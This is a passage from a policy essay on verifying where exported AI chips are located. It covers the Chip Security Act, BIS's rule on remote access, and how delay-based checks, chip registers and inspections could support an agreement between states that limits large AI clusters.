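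Location checks would mostly miss small-scale smuggling. If eight of a site's 500 GPUs were smuggled out, the site would look like any other with a few broken machines, and inspectors would not travel overseas to look for one server. The shipments that C4ADS traced were about that size on average.

### The Chip Security Act

No US law yet requires location checks for exported AI chips generally. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced versions of the Chip Security Act, which would move toward such a requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on 26 March 2026. The official action line, as copied in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* both give the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House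 After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

The committee text would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips exported to or moved between foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised version for the annual defense bill. Its permitted mechanisms include:

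- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certification that all the chips are accounted for, by a US company or another organization that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based checks using a trusted landmark server.

The certification, which the bill calls an "attestation", is a company's assurance and is unrelated to the chip's signature. The certifying company must also have continuous control of the chips. This option would suit an American cloud provider with its own data centers abroad, which could satisfy the law without timing any chip's responses. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are also optional, because Commerce can choose among the mechanisms.

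The reporting duty may matter more than the choice of mechanism. Under the committee text, companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted. They would therefore have to report a chip that stayed unresponsive, even without evidence that it had moved. They would also have to report attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism. Huizenga's June version allows Commerce to include this duty in its rule but does not require it.

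| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reporting failed checks | Required within 180 days | Required, with a rule due in one year | Left to Commerce |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Required | Left to Commerce | Left to Commerce |

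Both 2026 versions also let Commerce decide whether to keep a record of each chip's location and user. Without that record, a landmark operator would not know which chips should respond or where they should be. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal background, would make the record mandatory.

Some of the June wording would suit delay-based checks. Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions, such as landmarks in Malaysia and Singapore but audits in Hanoi, where the Chinese border is too close for reliable timing. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to chips, and a firmware update to make the GPU reply faster would involve neither. Commerce would also have to estimate the cost of defeating possible mechanisms at scale, and nobody has published an estimate for defeating them with copied keys.

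The requirement would apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a GPU already in Malaysia that stays with its owner would apparently be exempt. Commerce could also waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and did not serve national security, but only after other export-control powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips.

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were circulating revised wording for the final bill, including provisions from the Chip Security Act. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. The Act was still a proposal in early December, so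 its deadlines and reporting duty could change again. If it passed that month with the one-year deadline, the first mechanisms would be due in December 2027. Rehman calculates that stronger ones could take about four years from enactment.

### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters argue that the technology largely exists. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, said so in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* (May 2025), and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this."

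Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia never put the remark in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His account fits the company's earlier statement that software-based checks are technically feasible. But the bill also permits audits and company certification, so Nvidia could implement "this" without being able to time a signed answer from every GPU it sells.

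The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026. Newsroom America quotes it as calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "New" and "untested" are fair descriptions of delay-based checks on AI chips, but much less so of on-site audits, which Nvidia already carries out. Whether delay-based checks are feasible depends on the place and on how long a GPU takes to sign.

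Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a broader objection to the 2025 version, that a tracking mandate does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. The later version partly addresses this by allowing several mechanisms. But honest buyers might still have to host inspectors or wait for their next delivery because something like a bad cable caused a false alarm.

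CSET suggests a compromise in which companies first choose their own form of location check, and BIS decides what to require after a test period. This would give the industry the trial it says is missing. But if every company chose paper certification, the trial would produce no data on ping-based checks. Commerce could avoid this by having at least a few large exporters test them.

The problem Rehman raises with "periodic" inspections is easier to fix. Inspectors should arrive at random times or with very little notice, so that the operator has no time to prepare. The wording doesn't forbid this, and Commerce could require it in its rule.

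### Who is using the chip

A GPU in Johor can pass every location check while a company in Beijing uses all its computing power over the internet. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this remote use because it covers only hardware that physically entered China.

For years, renting access to AI chips seemed to be legal. BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there served customers in China.

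A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows that AI chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centers serving companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, or about 750 H100s. Data centers that share workloads count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several linked buildings.

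The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If an operator later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it needs a license even though the chips have not moved, so a location check would not detect the change. Data centers that already provide such services have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

BIS instead relies on customer records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters must keep evidence of how a data center checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data center won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve this before shipping. These checks have the same weakness as the hardware controls, because a Chinese company can rent chips through a shell company in Singapore just as a smuggler can buy them through one.

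The rule's legal basis is also disputed. BIS claims that its 2023 rules already barred renting AI chips to Chinese companies through third countries. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a separate bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority.

Location is becoming a less complete test of whether a chip in China is there lawfully. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. If those sales resume, an H200 in Shenzhen could be lawful. Delay measurements from a landmark could not distinguish an approved buyer's building from an unapproved one across the street, so BIS would also have to check who owned each chip and who was using it.

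The November rule could make location checks more useful. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. BIS can therefore refuse to license further exports to a buyer in Malaysia whose earlier chips have stopped responding to location checks. BIS may also have more smuggled chips to look for. Chinese companies had less reason to pay a smuggler's prices while they could rent computing power abroad. If data centers there now turn them away, some of that demand will probably return to the gray market.

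## What location checks can do for an agreement between states

A smuggler has to hide diverted chips from American investigators and often from the government of the country he works in. A state that breaks an agreement controls its own police, networks and buildings. It can assign a laboratory to study the chips for years before it cheats. It can also refuse to run the location software, whereas a reseller who refuses may lose his supplier.

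An agreement would also require more precise location checks than export controls, for which it is enough to show that a chip is outside China. Under an agreement, Chinese chips could be in China lawfully, and the other side would want to know whether they were in the buildings China had declared or in a secret cluster a short drive away. To rule out a hidden site 30 km from the declared building, a landmark inside that building would have to receive the chip's reply within 0.2 ms, the time light takes to make the round trip in a vacuum. If the chip took 7 ms to sign its reply, the distance bound would be at least 1,050 km. Unless the checker knew the minimum signing time almost exactly, the landmark would need quick unsigned replies like those in Brands and Chaum's protocol.

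Some parts of location checking would be easier under an agreement, though. A state that complies wants its chips to pass, so it can lay a direct cable from the landmark to the chips and avoid the detours that cause false alarms. The agreement can also make refusing to answer a check a violation in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, where refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a real violation.

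### A hypothetical limit on large clusters

Suppose two rival states, each with 2 million AI chips in 500 declared buildings, agree that neither will operate a cluster of more than 10,000 chips without the other's consent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a similar scale, defining large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months.

The states begin with a register of every chip's identity, public key, owner and building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes such a register and notes that it might not need keys if the states were content to update it only after inspections. Inspectors could instead stick glitter to each chip and photograph the pattern, which would be hard to reproduce. Delay-based checks do not help find chips missing from the register, because a landmark can challenge only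 listed chips.

Next, the states install landmarks in or beside all 500 buildings. If each landmark server costs $25,000 a year, two per building would cost $25 million a year for each state's sites, which is very little compared with the price of the chips. A fast answer then shows that a listed key is in or near its listed building, provided that the state hosting the landmark has not tampered with it.

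Every chip then has to answer a challenge once a day. Harack and colleagues call a similar exchange a liveness ping and point out that if chips had to answer every few seconds, their owner would have little chance to modify them unnoticed. These checks work only if nobody has copied the keys, so they suggest that both sides monitor the supply chain and that inspectors attend the installation.

With this many chips, ordinary breakdowns can hide a lot of cheating. If 2% of the chips are broken on a typical day, 40,000 do not respond, which is four times the number in the largest permitted cluster. If a state moved another 10,000 chips to a secret site and reported them as broken, the share of chips not responding would rise only from 2% to 2.5%.

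Inspectors therefore have to see the chips reported as broken. If 10,000 of the 50,000 silent chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 14 of the 50,000 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gone. Without the daily challenges, inspectors would have to choose from all 2 million chips and ask to see about 600 for the same chance. The answers have to be timed because the missing chips could otherwise keep answering from the secret site through a relay. If the state has copied the missing chips' keys, however, those chips still appear to answer on time. Inspectors then have to ask to see about 600 again, and must examine each chip's hardware instead of trusting its signature.

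Once inspectors discover that chips are missing, the other state has to decide how to respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests increasingly severe steps for ambiguous cases: asking for an explanation, investigating the site more closely, demanding more intrusive checks, or demanding that the suspected state shut down some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

Inspectors also need the right to visit undeclared buildings at short notice, since the landmarks won't reveal where those buildings are. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse this right to see places unrelated to the agreement. They are less worried about visits to data centers, where an inspector would see little beyond the layout, the hardware and its connections. Inspectors visited much more sensitive sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 between the United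 States and the Soviet Union.

### Unregistered, domestic and disconnected chips

A state could build a secret cluster without moving any registered chips if it left enough others off the register from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would therefore have states locate existing chips as well as track new ones. Existing chips in China include smuggled ones, which their owners may have hidden from the Chinese government too. By Epoch AI's median estimate, about 1.5% of the smuggled computing power would be enough for a secret cluster as powerful as 10,000 H100s.

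Exempting small owners would leave another gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers an exemption for people who have only a few chips, but a hundred companies with a hundred exempt chips each could together supply 10,000. Gaming GPUs might also escape the register. The same paper calculates that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the theoretical computing power of 33 H100s, so about 30,000 would match 10,000 H100s by that measure.

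States would have to find unregistered chips by other means. Suppliers' records, satellite images and tips from employees could reveal a hidden data center, although satellites might miss one that was underground or underwater. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing declared sites with information about the electricity grid, but states consider the details sensitive.

Domestically made chips are a problem even if the state registers every one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential-computing features, so Huawei's chips may be able to sign a challenge. But an American checker would have to trust that Huawei had not kept copies of the signing keys or given them to the Chinese government. China would have the same doubt about Nvidia's keys in American data centers.

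Neither side could rule out a backdoor by examining the other's chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to image all the transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. Taking apart a few dozen chips therefore cannot guarantee that the others have no backdoor.

The two states could instead build a small signing device together, inspect it, and seal one into every server. With eight chips per server, each state would need 250,000 devices. The landmarks would then locate the device, and the checker would have to rely on the seal to know that the chips were still with it. Harack and colleagues think it is very difficult to secure seals and other tamper protection against a state willing to spend enough time and money. They expect that verification hardware may need to be designed jointly, and note that work on the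 INF Treaty's verification tools began years before the treaty was signed.

Domestic chips will probably become more important in China now that Nvidia has halted its H200 shipments there. *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* (Tom's Hardware) reported that analysts expect the Chinese government and companies to keep investing heavily in domestic chips, including Huawei's.

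Landmarks on the internet also cannot reach chips that military or intelligence agencies keep off outside networks. A sealed landmark inside the building could time those chips over a local cable and store the results for inspectors to collect. But between visits, nobody outside could tell where the landmark was, so the state might move it together with the chips.

Harack and colleagues suggest that a state or another known institution could take responsibility for chips kept off outside networks without revealing their exact location, and back its claims with inspections on request. The agreement could also limit how many of these chips each state may have. With a limit of 5,000, for example, a state could not build a forbidden cluster from those chips alone.

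### Location without knowledge of use

Even if every registered chip passed its location check, the checker would not know what the chips were doing. A state could train a prohibited model in a declared building or connect several buildings into one cluster. Harack and colleagues assume that training across distant data centers will be almost as efficient as training in one place, so that their plans do not depend on distributed training being impractical. If that assumption holds, a state could exceed the 10,000-chip limit by connecting three declared buildings with 4,000 chips each, without moving any chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, suggests that an agreement might have to prohibit research on distributed training methods because they would endanger verification.

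*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared uses of chips are described accurately, that those uses follow the rules, that declared clusters have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden clusters. Location checks help only with the last. Since a cheater will exploit whichever task the checker does worst, better location checks would add little if the checker couldn't tell what declared clusters were being used for.

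The same paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. One uses security features on the AI chips and could reveal the most about what the chips are doing. But current features appear unlikely to withstand a determined state, and the paper calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Two more layers use separate devices, one to read the traffic between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The remaining three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need less new technology. The layers that use separate devices rely partly on inspecting random samples of chips to detect hidden clusters. Remote location checks could help inspectors choose where to go.

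Harack and colleagues include location verification among several hardware mechanisms, but their main plan for regulating data centers does not depend on it. They propose installing special verification hardware in data centers and using another data center, which both sides have inspected, to test models without revealing them. They think this could not work today but could after about five years of serious effort.

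MIRI's draft would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, because checking how a state uses them probably requires it. Inspectors in the building can also see which chips are there, so landmarks would matter mainly at sites they visit less often.

### China's reaction to location features

China has treated American location features as a possible security threat. In the summer of 2025, soon after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors in its chips, and the company denied that there were any.

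A denial about existing chips cannot rule out later changes, because Nvidia controls which firmware its GPUs accept. In a 2024 report, IAPS emphasized that delay-based checks would let owners prove roughly where their chips were and would not allow invasive, unilateral monitoring. That is true of the timed exchange itself, but in the same report IAPS also discussed disabling or slowing chips whose location regulators could not confirm. A Chinese regulator would therefore have reason to ask what might follow a location check.

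China's response to the November 2026 rule on remote access, which does not concern location features, suggests how it might react if the US imposed a tracking requirement on its own. According to The Business Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

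Despite these objections, China might accept checks that applied equally to both countries. The Business Times also reported that American and Chinese officials were expected to hold a first AI dialogue on safety issues. Equal checks would require the US to let China challenge chips in American data centers, and the US might be just as reluctant.

### Who would run the landmarks

Whoever runs the landmarks would have a map of the other side's AI data centers and would see when large numbers of chips went offline. In a war, the map could help an enemy choose targets. Harack and colleagues therefore consider precise location a serious security problem for organizations such as militaries, and suggest that less precise methods might help. But a less precise check is of little use for this agreement if it cannot tell a declared building from a secret one nearby. *Verifying International Agreements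 on AI* treats the security risk as less serious, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

A state could keep control of its landmarks by placing them in its embassy and consulates, but these would often be too far from the chips. Ulanqab, a Chinese data-center city, is about 300 km from Beijing, so a round trip through straight fiber takes at least 3 ms. In that time, a signal moving at the speed of light in a vacuum could travel 450 km each way, so a landmark in Beijing could only show that the chips are within 450 km. That area also includes Tianjin, Taiyuan and Hohhot, and a secret cluster could be in any of them.

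The states could instead put two landmarks in each declared building, one belonging to each side. The checking state would rely only on its own landmark. The host state's landmark would keep a separate record of the chips' signed answers, which would help protect the host from a false accusation. If the records disagreed, inspectors could visit. Both states would need to inspect and seal the landmarks, since the host might tamper with the checking state's landmark and would worry that it contained spying equipment.

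An international body might be easier for both states to accept. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a technical body with staff from certain member states. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools for use with AI.

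*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a third party may take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services, which have often alerted the IAEA to violations. As a compromise, it suggests that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Such staff could also maintain landmarks.

The key records are easier to share because both states could hold all the public keys without being able to forge an answer. Neither the states nor the international body should have copies of the secret keys.

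It is harder for states to share a list of chip locations without revealing where all their chips are. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. One such tool is the cryptographic commitment, which Brands and Chaum's protocol also uses. Each state could commit to its whole list and then reveal only the entries that the other side chose at random.

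In the hypothetical agreement, a sample large enough to catch a missing cluster would still reveal to the other side where most of the data centers were. If the chips were spread evenly over the 500 buildings, a random sample of 600 chips, which is about the size needed, would come from about 350 of them. Commitments could hide details such as who owned the chips outside the sample, but the states would have to accept that their rivals knew the locations of their declared sites.

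### Deterrence, warning time and false confidence

Location checks may be worth having even if a state could defeat them. If a state openly stopped 10,000 chips from responding to the landmarks, the other side would know within a day. If inspectors needed three weeks to confirm that the chips were gone, and the state needed four months to train a model on them, the other side would have about three months to respond before training finished. To avoid giving this warning, the state would have to copy thousands of keys or obtain unregistered chips. Either would involve more people, any of whom might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service.

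A successful demonstration against smugglers is little evidence that location checks would work against a state. IAPS thought that a location check combined with a chip register would make large-scale deception impractical for "most non nation-states", a claim that does not cover the parties to an agreement between states. A state may be able to extract a server's keys, make its own chips and take over a landmark, none of which a reseller who has shipped a server to Shenzhen can do. If such a state kept passing the checks while it trained a prohibited model, the other side might restrain its own AI development because it trusted a false result.

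Which argument is stronger depends largely on where a state gets its chips. Harack and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML supplies all the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production. If both sides could count the chips leaving a few such factories, a cheater would have to build most of its secret cluster from registered chips, and daily challenges would make that much harder to hide. If a state made many good chips in its own unmonitored factories, it could build the cluster without moving any registered chips.

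It remains unclear how well the keys and landmarks would withstand attacks by a state's laboratories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends pilot programs for verification technology, followed by attempts to defeat it, perhaps by intelligence agencies, before anyone manufactures it at scale. A fair test of location checks would give an intelligence agency a few hundred chips, a laboratory and a year to try to move the chips to another building while they still appeared to respond from the first.
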